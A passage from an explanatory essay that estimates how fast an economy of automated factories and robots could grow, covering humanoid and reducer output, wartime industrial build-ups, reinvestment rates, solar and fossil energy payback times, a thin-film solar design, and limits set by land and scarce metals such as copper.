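| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month figure for humanoids is the least reliable guide to the future. Output is still tiny, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity, since few of the machines can do useful work yet. Output can grow much more slowly once a market matures, as it has for robotic arms, which factories have used for decades.

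The tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of precision reducers, sets of gears between a motor and a joint that turn the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another, and the world makes about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second each year. If humanoid makers bought all of these, they would have enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

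Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips because they need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output by a factor of 10 to 30 by 2030.

New factories also take time. With unlimited money, a company could probably build a robot factory in China in six to nine months, but in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an American car plant to make robots takes six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

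If robots become good enough to replace most manual workers at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They expect output to be about 200,000 a year when the surge begins. If it then rose at a steady percentage rate to between 5 and 10 million, manufacturers would make 4 to 8 million robots in those three years. A fourth year at the same growth rate would bring the total to between 13 and 28 million, which is consistent with Binder's 20 million.

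The two estimates describe slightly different situations. Denain and Rivière assume that people do all the work, so expansion could be faster than they estimate if robots helped build robots. But they count production worldwide, and much of the fastest expansion would take place in China. Binder's robots are all in the United States. An American government that had lost access to Chinese factories and parts would probably need longer.

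### How fast industries have grown before

Several industries have grown this fast in wartime. The growth figures below come from Denain and Rivière.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the build-up | Doubling time during the build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | almost none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
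| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | almost none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

The American aircraft industry is the best-documented example. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, gives its output by weight as 24.6 million pounds in 1940 and 1.1 billion in 1944. Output thus grew 45-fold, doubling about every nine months. Factory space grew perhaps twelvefold and the workforce perhaps sixteenfold. The rest of the increase came from better methods, as companies that had built aircraft by hand switched to assembly lines. Boeing's Seattle plant, for example, needed 35,400 hours of labour for each B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

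One of the main limits was a shortage of experienced managers. The five leading aircraft companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later, and they could not train managers quickly enough. AI systems that could manage a factory might remove this limit.

Peacetime growth has been slower. Chinese steelmakers raised their output from about 130 million tons in 2000 to about 640 million in 2010, doubling it roughly every four years. The world installed about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2010 and roughly 600 in 2024, a doubling every two to three years. Both industries had to find customers and workers, and neither was trying to grow as fast as physically possible.

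All these industries drew on a much larger economy for their machines, materials and electricity. While aircraft production grew 45-fold, the US economy as a whole less than doubled. These cases therefore make it believable that machinery and metals could double within months, as they do at the start of Binder's transition. They provide much less support for the later stage, when the power supply and every other essential industry must also double every year or so.

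### Who would buy so much

Growth also depends on continued demand for what the factories make. A family might buy a second car but hardly a hundredth, and without buyers there is little reason to build more factories.

During the first doublings, much of the output is machines, steel and buildings, which other factories buy. An owner who controlled the whole supply chain would not need to sell anything, just as a farmer who sows the entire harvest doesn't need a buyer for the grain. Growth can therefore continue without consumers for a while, but most private investors expect to sell to somebody eventually and would stop building early if they foresaw no final customers.

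Ordinary consumers could absorb more than three doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. But robots that do all the work would take away most wages, so how much people could buy would depend on how much of the income governments or owners shared with them.

Governments can create demand for goods that consumers don't want. In the 1940s, government orders for bombers and other aircraft carried the American aircraft industry through more than five doublings. But by the spring of 1944, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the country was building more aircraft than it could use, and began to cut production.

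Rivalry could sustain growth for much longer, because each competitor wants to produce more than the other. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start with equal economies that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. A government that feared its neighbour would find that gap hard to ignore. Rivalry is a weaker motive for a country that is already far ahead, so a leader might slow down before reaching any physical limit.

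The demand objection is therefore weak for the first three or four doublings, which are all a large economy needs to transform its position. It is stronger for someone who starts with a 100-ton seed and plans to outgrow the world, because that takes more than twenty doublings. Even then, demand would become a problem only late, because output would be too small to saturate any market during most of those doublings.

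### How much to reinvest

People would probably want to consume some of the gains as they went along. A standard economic model, named after Frank Ramsey, weighs consumption now against greater consumption later. It gives the best growth rate as

(g − ρ) / η.

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. With g = 0.6 and ρ = 0.02, that average gives growth of 0.43 a year, a doubling time of about 19 months. If η is 2, growth falls to 0.29 a year and the doubling time rises to 29 months. Without any consumption, the economy would double in 14 months.

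Such models assume a patient planner with no enemies. A military race would raise investment, while fear of a catastrophe would lower it, since people who doubt they will live to enjoy the future have little reason to save for it. Binder therefore also set a fixed maximum for the share of output invested, including the replacement of worn-out equipment, and calculated when energy output would first double. All these cases assume that plants run round the clock and that nobody's consumption falls below today's level.

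| Maximum share of output invested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Raising the investment rate from 50% to 70% shortens the first doubling by only about two months, because the machinery and metal industries can't expand fast enough to use the extra money. Building plants faster helps much more. The investment rate has a larger effect on the second doubling, which, with a half-year lag, takes 2.3 years at 50% but 3.2 years at 30%.

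An investment rate of 50% would be very high for the United States, but China has invested more than 40% of its output for about two decades. A government willing to hold back consumption that much could get most of the available speed, but for the first few years most of the visible results would be machine works, steel mills and power stations.

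## Energy as a limit on the speed of growth

Every new factory, mine and robot needs energy, so in steady growth the energy supply has to expand as fast as everything it powers. Better efficiency can let the machinery grow faster than its energy supply for a while, but not through many doublings. Building power stations and solar panels also takes energy, which limits growth however cheap labour becomes.

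A power source's energy payback time P is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as went into making it, counting everything from mining onwards. By the payback formula, the energy supply can grow at a rate g of at most

g = 1 / P.

The solar panel in Binder's earlier example takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, so it allows growth of at most 10% a day, or one doubling a week. An economy that runs on such panels can't outgrow them for long, even if labour and machines are free.

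### What present power sources allow

Other industries have payback times too. A steel industry needs steel for its own mills, for the machines that equip them, for the factories that make those machines, and so on. Its payback time is how long it must run to produce that much steel. Binder used the US input-output tables to calculate these times for an economy in which machines do all the work and plants run round the clock with normal downtime, without offices and other things that only people need. He compared a version that runs on today's mix of fuels with an all-electric version that runs on present-day solar panels.

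| | Today's fuels | All-electric, on solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Payback: electric power generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback: oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback: machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback: iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Payback: computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

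With solar panels, power generation alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the needs of other industries reduce it to 0.48.

The whole economy grows much more slowly than most of these payback times would allow, because each one includes only an industry's need for its own product. In the two-product economy described earlier, machines have a payback time of one year, which would allow a growth rate of 1 a year. The actual rate is 0.618 a year, because the machines also have to build power plants.

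Energy is the tightest single limit even with today's fuels, but other limits are nearly as tight. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. In the solar economy, making energy free would roughly triple the growth rate.

These rates appear to leave out construction lags. Including lags lowers Binder's comparable figure from 1.15 to 0.88 a year, which corresponds to an average delay of three to four months. The same delay would reduce the solar economy's growth rate from 0.48 to about 0.42 a year and lengthen its doubling time to 20 months.

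### Fossil fuel and nuclear power

Since fossil fuels allow growth more than twice as fast, an owner who wanted to grow quickly would start with them. But each doubling uses a lot of fuel. Binder estimates that making the buildings and equipment that now exist took about a third of all the oil ever extracted and about a quarter of all the gas. He then calculates how much fuel a larger stock would take to build.

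| | Oil (billion barrels) | Natural gas (trillion cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted so far | 1,572 | 150 |
| Still recoverable | about 1,500 | about 790 |
| Needed for twice today's capital stock | 700 to 1,000 | 75 |
| Needed for five times | 2,500 to 3,500 | 300 |
| Needed for ten times | more than exists | 675 |

Oil could therefore support about one doubling. Gas could support about three, although by the third, extracting it would take three to four times as much capital per cubic metre. Coal would last much longer. People have used about 400 billion tons of it, and more than 10,000 billion remain, mostly in deep or thin seams that take more equipment to mine. Companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, so the trucks could keep running if oil ran short.

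Emissions are the stronger objection. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) reports that a gas power plant emits about 525 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and a rooftop solar system in Central Europe about 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, counting its whole life, including manufacture. An economy that grew eightfold on today's fuels would emit roughly eight times as much each year. Binder considers burning coal on this scale catastrophic for the climate. But warming builds up over time, and a government that expected to win a race within five years might accept it.

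Fossil fuels can also pay for the switch to solar power. Suppose a country diverts an amount of energy F each year to building solar plants with a payback time P, and reinvests everything those plants produce. Solar output S then grows in the same way as the automated sector in Binder's model of the transition:

S = F × (e^(t/P) − 1).

If F is a tenth of the country's present energy supply and P is 1.6 years, solar output matches the present supply in just under four years. This calculation covers only energy and assumes factories can make the panels that fast. Still, it suggests that the first doublings need not wait for solar power to be built up from nothing.

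Nuclear power uses no fossil fuels and avoids most emissions. Binder finds that its physical minimum payback time is days to weeks, much like that of solar or fossil power. But reactors are large and slow to build. If a reactor could repay its energy in one year but took six years to build, so that the average component waited three years before being used, the lag formula would give a growth rate of 0.35 a year, or a doubling time of two years. Small reactors from a production line might do better, but nobody has built them in large numbers. Fusion plants would probably be even larger, and wind and hydropower are too limited in scale. Solar power is therefore the main candidate for long-run growth, which makes its payback time important.

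### Checking the payback time of solar panels

Other researchers mostly report payback times somewhat shorter than Binder's 1.6 years. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a regular survey from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, gives a payback time of about one year, depending on location. An earlier edition gave 0.44 years for a Chinese-made rooftop system in India and 1.42 years for the same system in Canada (summarised in pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV*, 2021).

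Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count energy. They usually measure the energy used to make a panel as primary energy, which includes the heat that power stations waste when they burn fuel to make electricity. Some compare this figure directly with the electricity the panel delivers. Others first convert that electricity into the fuel a power station would have burned to produce it, which divides the payback time by two or three.

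*Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) compares the energy needed to build a large solar plant directly with the electricity it delivers. Building the plant takes 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours (MWh) per kilowatt of peak capacity. In Central Europe, each kilowatt delivers 1.1 to 1.2 MWh a year, so the plant takes 1.7 to 2 years to produce as much energy as was used to build it. In deserts, where output is 1.8 to 2.0 MWh a year, it takes 1.0 to 1.2 years. Beck notes that studies covering more of the supply chain find about 3.5 to 4 MWh per kilowatt, which would mean about two years even in a desert. The direct comparison is somewhat too pessimistic for an economy whose factories run on solar electricity, because no energy is lost as waste heat in power stations. Binder's 1.6 years therefore looks reasonable, and one to two years is a fair range for present technology.

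The factory data behind such studies are now much better. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026) combined 83 assessments of factories at different stages of production. The assessments all came from bids for French solar contracts, which reward low-carbon manufacturing, so these factories may be cleaner than average. But manufacturing is improving so quickly that some of the figures may already be too high.

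A more serious gap here is that *Sustainability outlook for leading silicon photovoltaic technologies from 2023–2034 in Europe* (Willis, Rigby and colleagues, 2026) leaves out manufacturing equipment. That hardly matters when a factory makes panels for decades, but if the number of factories has to double every year, the energy used to build them becomes a large part of the total energy used.

Solar power is currently growing well below its energy limit, held back more by demand, money and grid connections than by energy. IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2026), from the International Energy Agency's solar programme, reports that the world added about 698 gigawatts in 2025 and ended the year with nearly 3,000, so capacity grew by about 30%. If the energy payback time is one year, making the new panels took about a quarter of the energy that existing panels produced.

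### How much energy materials must take

A shorter payback time requires either less energy per kilogram of material or fewer kilograms. Thermodynamics limits the first option. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron, whatever the process. Steelmaking today takes about 13 MJ. Aluminium binds oxygen more tightly, so its minimum is 29 MJ per kilogram, and present smelters use about 54 MJ of electricity. Both industries therefore use about twice the minimum energy, and decades of effort have barely changed that ratio.

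Using less energy usually takes more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat. This can be worthwhile in a slow-growing economy, but a self-replicating factory would also have to copy the extra equipment.

For some materials, the chemical minimum has little effect on how much energy production takes. Copper ore often contains sulphur, and burning the sulphur releases more heat than freeing the copper requires, so the theoretical minimum is below zero. In practice, producing copper takes about 37 MJ per kilogram, because miners have to dig up and crush roughly 200 tons of rock for each ton of metal.

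Binder estimates that if every process in his solar design used the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would fall by only a factor of three or four. Using less material can shorten it far more.

### A solar panel made of plastic film

Much of the material in a conventional solar panel serves only to help it survive for decades. Glass makes up more than 70% of the panel's mass (Sekkat, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment*). Making glass takes a lot of energy. So do purifying silicon and growing it into crystals, which Willis and colleagues identify as the steps in making a wafer that use the most energy. If the stock of panels doubles every few months, most panels are nearly new, so a long lifespan adds little value.

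Binder therefore designed, with help from the AI model Claude, a solar power system meant to last only one year. Its panels are plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture.

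A square metre of this film weighs about 100 grams, including staples, and takes 4.1 MJ to make. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates that much energy in 1.2 days. Making it takes about 4.5 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of peak capacity, compared with 1,200 for conventional modules in Beck's figures. Nearly all of this reduction, which is more than 250-fold, comes from using less material.

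The panels also need cables, converters to raise the voltage, transmission lines and storage. For storage, Binder chose iron-air batteries, which release energy as iron rusts and store it by turning the rust back into iron. They waste almost half the electricity that goes into them, but iron ore takes so little energy to produce that each MJ of storage capacity takes only 3.8 MJ to build. The time the complete system takes to return the energy used to build it depends mainly on how far the power has to travel.

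| Distance to the factories | Payback without storage | Payback with overnight storage |
|---|---|---|
| Next door | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

Over long distances, storage saves energy. Without storage, a line has to carry the midday peak and carries nothing at night, so it needs about two and a half times as much metal for the same average power. At 1,000 km with storage, cables, converters and lines account for almost two-thirds of the energy needed to build the system, and the film for a sixth. Building factories beside the solar fields can therefore more than halve the time the system takes to generate the energy used to build it.

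Over its lifetime, the 1,000 km film system returns about 35 times the energy that went into it. A conventional panel that takes a year to recover the energy used to make it and lasts 30 years returns almost as much. The film system supports faster growth because it delivers its 35-fold return within a year.

### Factories, delays and transport

A ten-day payback time would allow doubling in about a week if building factories took no energy. At this speed, it takes a lot of energy per unit of output, because each factory has had little time to produce anything. In an economy that grows at a rate g, the average machine is 1/g old, which is 20 days at 5% a day.

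Binder gives the example of an aluminium smelting cell that takes 2.6 million MJ to build and produces metal embodying 62 million MJ each year. The cell therefore has to run for about 16 days before its output embodies as much energy as the cell itself. Building the cell adds about 80% to the energy needed to make each kilogram of aluminium if the cell runs for 20 days, and 0.2% if it runs for 20 years.

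Suppose step i in making the system adds dᵢ days to the payback time directly and uses equipment that must run for bᵢ days to match its own energy. The full payback time is then

P = P₀ + gS, where P₀ = Σ dᵢ and S = Σ dᵢbᵢ.

Since g = 1/P, the growth rate satisfies

Sg² + P₀g = 1.

For the 1,000 km system with storage, P₀ is 10.4 days and S is 154, which gives g = 0.054 a day. The doubling time rises from 7 to 13 days.

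Delays lengthen the doubling time slightly, to 16 days. Most steps take hours, but refining copper takes about a week, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Binder estimates that robots could build most of the factories in two to three weeks and the hottest furnaces in five. If materials also spent up to 12 days in transit between steps, his four main designs would still double in ten days to a month.

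The estimates for the factories are a weak point, since Binder had Claude estimate both how light they could be and how quickly robots could build them. Most of the estimated factories are between one and six times lighter than their present-day equivalents. If they were as heavy as today's, the system would double in 32 days, before any delays. This result is reassuring about the weight estimates, but it doesn't test the building times.

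Building now takes far longer than a few weeks. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives two to four years for delivery of a large transformer and seven to ten years or more for a high-voltage line, much of it spent on permits, routing and lawsuits. With an average delay of one year, even a ten-day energy payback time and factories that took no energy to build would allow only one doubling every three months. A government that wanted the full benefit of the film would have to clear land and approve power lines well in advance, or put the factories next to the panels.

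Even if the power supply could double in weeks, the whole economy would take at least five and a half months to double with other industries as they are now, and that figure assumes free energy. Binder thinks that production of robots, vehicles and chips may be harder to speed up than energy production. The film's main effect would be to remove the penalty for giving up fossil fuels.

### How much of this has been shown to work

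Some of Binder's assumptions are cautious. He assumes that industrial processes will need as much energy as they do today, and he uses a lower figure for sunshine than Beck gives for deserts. He also assumes that panels convert 25% of sunlight into electricity, based on a laboratory record of 28% for cells with two perovskite layers. Sekkat and colleagues report that the record has since reached 30.1%.

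The film itself is much less certain. Sekkat and colleagues describe perovskite tandem cells as still at an early stage, with an uncertain lifetime. The version closest to market puts perovskite on top of a silicon cell, so it would still need silicon, which takes a lot of energy to make. Nobody makes all-perovskite tandems at scale, let alone as a bare film that must survive a year of wind, hail and dust on open ground. Most of these cells also contain lead, so owners would have to collect huge areas of torn film every year or let the lead escape. Even the new inventories from Götz and colleagues reuse old data for perovskite cells on silicon, so there is little recent factory evidence for checking Binder's energy figures.

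Relying on the iron-air battery is also risky, because its catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and a year has 8,760. Lithium-ion batteries are proven, but Beck estimates that making them takes 300 to 700 times the energy they can hold, roughly 80 to 180 times Binder's figure for iron-air. With twelve hours of lithium-ion storage, the film system's energy payback time would rise from ten days to between five months and a year. A better fallback would be to run the factories only by day, without storage. The 1,000 km system could then still double in about 23 days.

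If the film fails, growth depends on conventional panels. In a desert, these repay their energy in a little over a year by Beck's figures, and twelve hours of lithium-ion storage raises that to one and a half to two years. This is close to the 1.6 years in Binder's solar economy, so proven solar technology can support a doubling time of around a year and a half, or somewhat more with construction lags.

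Owners without sunny land would do worse. In Central Europe, panels often produce less than a third as much in winter as in summer, a gap that overnight storage can't fill. Beck estimates that a fleet of wind turbines and solar panels there returns, over its life, 11 to 16 times the energy invested in it, but only 3 to 8 times if it has to store hydrogen for the winter.

Shortening the energy payback time would speed up growth a lot, even if energy were still not free. The economy doubles in 17 months with a payback time of 1.6 years, and would double in about five and a half months if energy were free. Linear interpolation between these points suggests that a payback time of six months would give a doubling time of about nine months. Reaching that payback time might require only lighter frames, thinner glass and less silicon.

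Energy also limits how fast nanotechnology could grow. Freitas and Merkle's example of a nanoscale replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, but a square metre of Binder's film needs more than a day to collect enough energy to make another. Solar-powered machines could copy themselves every 1,000 seconds only if they were extremely thin. Otherwise, they would need a large store of fuel. Binder expects that a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need weeks to double its energy supply. He cannot rule out a doubling time of several days if the economy did everything locally.

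## Ore, land and waste heat as limits on the size of growth

A long energy payback time slows each doubling but doesn't prevent the next one. Shortages of land and ore, and the heat that industry gives off, matter little at first but eventually stop growth, however fast the factories can copy themselves.

The simplest way to measure the room for growth is to count doublings. The world uses about 18 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) of power. Binder calculates that his plastic-film solar panels would deliver about 6,000 TW if they covered all the land on Earth. The number of doublings between the two is

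log₂(6,000 / 18) ≈ 8.4.

The absolute limit on solar power is not much further away. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), the Earth receives about 175,000 TW of sunlight, which is only 13 doublings above present power use. Better efficiency could only about double the amount of steel and aluminium made with the same energy.

Only an owner who starts with very little machinery can therefore double it thirty times. A 100-ton seed must double 24 times to match the world's manufacturing machinery, and can then double about eight more times.

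### How much land each doubling takes

The table assumes that the film delivers its sunny-site average of 40 watts per square metre everywhere.

| Doublings | Power | Share of all land | Roughly the area of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 TW | 0.3% | Sweden |
| 1 | 36 TW | 0.6% | Nigeria |
| 2 | 72 TW | 1.2% | Libya |
| 3 | 144 TW | 2.4% | India |
| 4 | 288 TW | 4.8% | Australia |
| 5 | 576 TW | 10% | Antarctica |
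| 6 | 1,152 TW | 19% | Africa |
| 7 | 2,304 TW | 39% | Europe and Asia |
| 8 | 4,608 TW | 77% | everything except Africa |

These shares are optimistic, because most land gets less sun than a desert. Conventional panels also need gaps between rows to avoid shading one another, and leaving half the ground bare allows one fewer doubling. Panels floating on the sea would add fewer than two doublings.

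After four doublings, the solar panels would just fit into the Sahara. A fifth doubling would need as much land again, and by the sixth the panels would compete with forests or with farms, which occupy about a third of all land. Five or six doublings is therefore a more realistic limit for solar power than eight.

A single country may have less room to grow. If the United States covered a tenth of its land with solar film, it could use about twelve times as much energy as it does now, or three and a half doublings. Japan could achieve only about one and a half doublings, even if it were as sunny as a desert. Nuclear power needs far less land, but it releases more heat.

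### Why poorer ore costs more

Miners usually take the richest accessible ore first, so later doublings depend on poorer ore. To produce copper, a mine and mill turn rock into a concentrate that is about 30% copper, and a smelter turns the concentrate into metal. Smelting a tonne of copper costs the same however poor the original ore was, but the cost of mining it rises roughly in proportion to 1/g, where g is the ore grade (the share of the rock that is metal), because miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock if the grade halves.

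*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this rule, which lies between two empirical results. Fizaine and Court found that halving the grade raises total energy use, including smelting, only about 1.5-fold. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found a steeper rise than the rule predicts for mining and milling alone, because mills have to grind poorer ore more finely.

Some metals eventually become abruptly harder to extract. The geologist Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, explained that in common rock a scarce metal doesn't form grains of its own. Its atoms replace similar atoms inside ordinary minerals, as lead replaces potassium in mica. Most metals form separate grains, which a mill can sort from the rest of the rock, only where natural processes have concentrated them to about 0.1%. Below that, a plant has to break down the whole mineral chemically. Skinner called this jump in difficulty the mineralogical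 barrier. He estimated that at most one part in 10,000 of a scarce metal in the Earth's crust is in ore minerals, the separate grains that are easier to process.

His estimates for copper, given here as kilograms of coal burned per kilogram of metal, show the size of the jump.

| Copper content | Sulphide ore | Ordinary rock, with the copper inside mica |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 4 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 19 | 188 |
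| 0.01% | 180 | 1,866 |

By Skinner's figures, extracting copper from ordinary rock takes about ten times as much energy as extracting it from sulphide ore of the same grade. Binder puts the increase at 100 to 1,000 times, which is compatible with this because ordinary rock also contains less copper. Rock at 0.01% copper takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as sulphide ore at 0.1%, which is about the poorest there is. Skinner's figures for rock are rough and probably too low, because he extrapolated them from a calculation for extracting aluminium from clay and assumed that the process would lose no metal.

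### Which metals run short

Iron and aluminium have no such barrier, because they are common enough to form their own minerals in many kinds of rock. Binder estimates how much more capital mines would need per ton of metal as the economy grew.

| Metal | Economy 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
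| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Copper is the most important of the scarce metals. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, the poorest ore mined would contain about 0.15% copper, which is close to the barrier, and Binder doubts that his estimates hold beyond that point.

Growing the economy tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings. Eight doublings would make it about 250 times larger, and with today's mix of materials it would contain about 200 billion tons of copper. Binder puts total copper resources, including undiscovered ones, at 5 to 6 billion tons. The larger economy would therefore have to use about 97% less copper per unit of output.

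Even iron would eventually have to come from ordinary rock. The world has roughly 30 billion tons of steel in use, and making 250 times as much would take nearly thirty times the iron in known deposits. But iron makes up 5.8% of the continental crust, so digging up average rock to a depth of about a third of a metre across all the world's land would provide enough, if plants could extract all the iron.

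Nickel ore is mostly low-grade, but potato-sized nodules on the Pacific floor contain about 270 million tons of the metal, twice as much as companies could profitably mine on land today. Nobody had mined the nodules commercially by 2025, and Binder thinks the main obstacle is regulation. The nodules would help less with copper, because they hold only about ten years' worth of copper at the present rate of production, and Skinner notes that it is bound inside manganese oxides.

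Some designs run short of particular elements much sooner. Binder lists how much of each element his film system would need, including for batteries and power lines. Dividing world reserves by those amounts gives the following limits.

| Element | Main use in the system | Reserves run out at | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | light-absorbing layers | 60 TW | 1.8 |
| Iodine | light-absorbing layers | 70 TW | 1.9 |
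| Tin | layers of the cell | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Nickel | batteries | 540 TW | 4.9 |
| Copper | cables and converters | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |

These limits count only the film in use at one time. Since the film lasts a year, its owner would have to recover nearly all the iodine and caesium from it every year. Without recycling, even 18 TW of film would use up the world's iodine reserves in four years. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and Binder expects that cells without caesium are possible. Conventional silicon panels need neither element.

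### Substitutes and scrap

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as large, which is a drawback in a robot's joints but acceptable in most machines.

Replacing copper with aluminium also greatly reduces the amount of rock that must be moved. *Rock-to-Metal Ratio* (Nassar, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that miners move about 510 tons of rock, including waste rock, for each ton of copper and about 7 for each ton of aluminium. Half a ton of aluminium replaces a ton of copper, so the switch cuts the rock moved from about 510 tons to less than 4. By Binder's figures, producing the half ton of aluminium takes about as much energy as producing the ton of copper.

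If bauxite, the usual ore of aluminium, ran short, clay could replace it in almost unlimited amounts, but aluminium would become more expensive. The calculation that Skinner used implies that preparing the clay, before any smelting, would take about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of aluminium, nearly twice the electricity that smelters now use.

Other metals are harder to replace. Strong magnets that work at high temperatures need dysprosium, which is so scarce in rare-earth ores that miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much of the other rare earths to get it. Magnets without rare earths store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors using them would be heavier. In *Second iron age ahead*, a 1976 article on the mineralogical barrier, Skinner also expects industry to turn to another metal whenever one runs short.

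Recycling contributes little while an economy is growing fast. If machines last ten years and output doubles every year, this year's scrap comes from machines made when output was 1/1,024 of its present level. That scrap can supply only about 0.1% of the metal that factories need. Recycling would become the main source of metal only after growth stopped.

Experts disagree about copper even at ordinary growth rates. *The economic potential of metalliferous sub-volcanic brines* warns that a world run on renewable energy would need more than five times as much copper, and that demand would exceed known reserves well before 2100. Arndt and Philibert (2025) argue that reserves have kept growing, and that new technology lets companies mine poorer ore without using much more energy. The past growth in reserves is a good reason not to treat present reserves as a fixed limit, but it took decades of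 exploration. An economy that doubled every year would need decades' worth of new deposits within a few years.

### How much dearer metal slows growth

In Binder's model, poorer ore barely slows growth, because mining of all kinds, including oil and gas, makes up only about 4% of what goes into new capital. He multiplies the capital that mines need by two to three for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and by about 1.5 for iron and other ores. The maximum growth rate then falls from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by roughly a week. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twenty times as much capital, the rate would fall only to 0.75.

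Binder considers this an overestimate because it ignores substitution. In one respect it is an underestimate, because he raises only the capital that mines need and not the energy or supplies they use. More importantly, the calculation leaves out how long mines take to open.

*AI and Mining*, an article in the trade magazine Panorama Minero, gives a global average of nearly 18 years from discovering a copper deposit to production. It contrasts this with five years for Mingomba in Zambia, where KoBold uses AI to guide exploration. The five years run from discovery to "development", which may mean the start of construction rather than the first copper production.

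As with chip plants, an owner whose demand doubles every year has to start mines long before they are needed. If a mine takes five years to open, the owner needs 31 unfinished mines for every working one, which would add up to 31% to the economy's capital if working mines made up 1% of it. A two-year wait would add only 3%. An 18-year wait would require about 260,000 unfinished mines for each working one, which is impossible.

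An owner in a hurry could skip exploration at first, because companies already know where about 2 billion tons of copper are, more than has been mined so far. The remaining delays include permits, financing and construction. Vespignani and Smyth (2024) argue that investors demand higher returns from mining projects with unsolved technical or other problems, to compensate for the risk, and that this could reduce the productivity gains from AI. A state could pay for the mines itself, but it would still have to solve those problems.

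Rapid growth would also require far more mining. Miners have extracted about 800 million tons of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling that stock in one year would require 35 times present annual production and mean digging up about 400 billion tons of rock, compared with the 9.4 billion tons dug up for copper in 2018. A growing economy could need much less copper if it used aluminium instead and didn't build more of the houses and consumer goods that contain copper.

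Disposing of that much rock is possible. In heaps 50 metres deep, it would cover about 5,000 square kilometres, a small fraction of the land the solar panels need. The waste can still endanger the area around it. Mills produce tailings, a wet slurry of ground rock that companies store behind dams, and some of these dams have collapsed. Waste containing sulphides can also leak acid for decades.

Arndt and Philibert consider mining's share of world water use small. Water is still scarce in dry mining regions such as northern Chile, but mines there can use desalinated seawater. If a mill needs 0.6 cubic metres of water per ton of ore, and desalinating each cubic metre and pumping it to an altitude of 3,000 metres takes about 50 MJ, this adds about 6 MJ to the 37 MJ now used per kilogram of copper. A determined government could therefore supply the water and manage the tailings, though neighbours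 might resist.

### Waste heat

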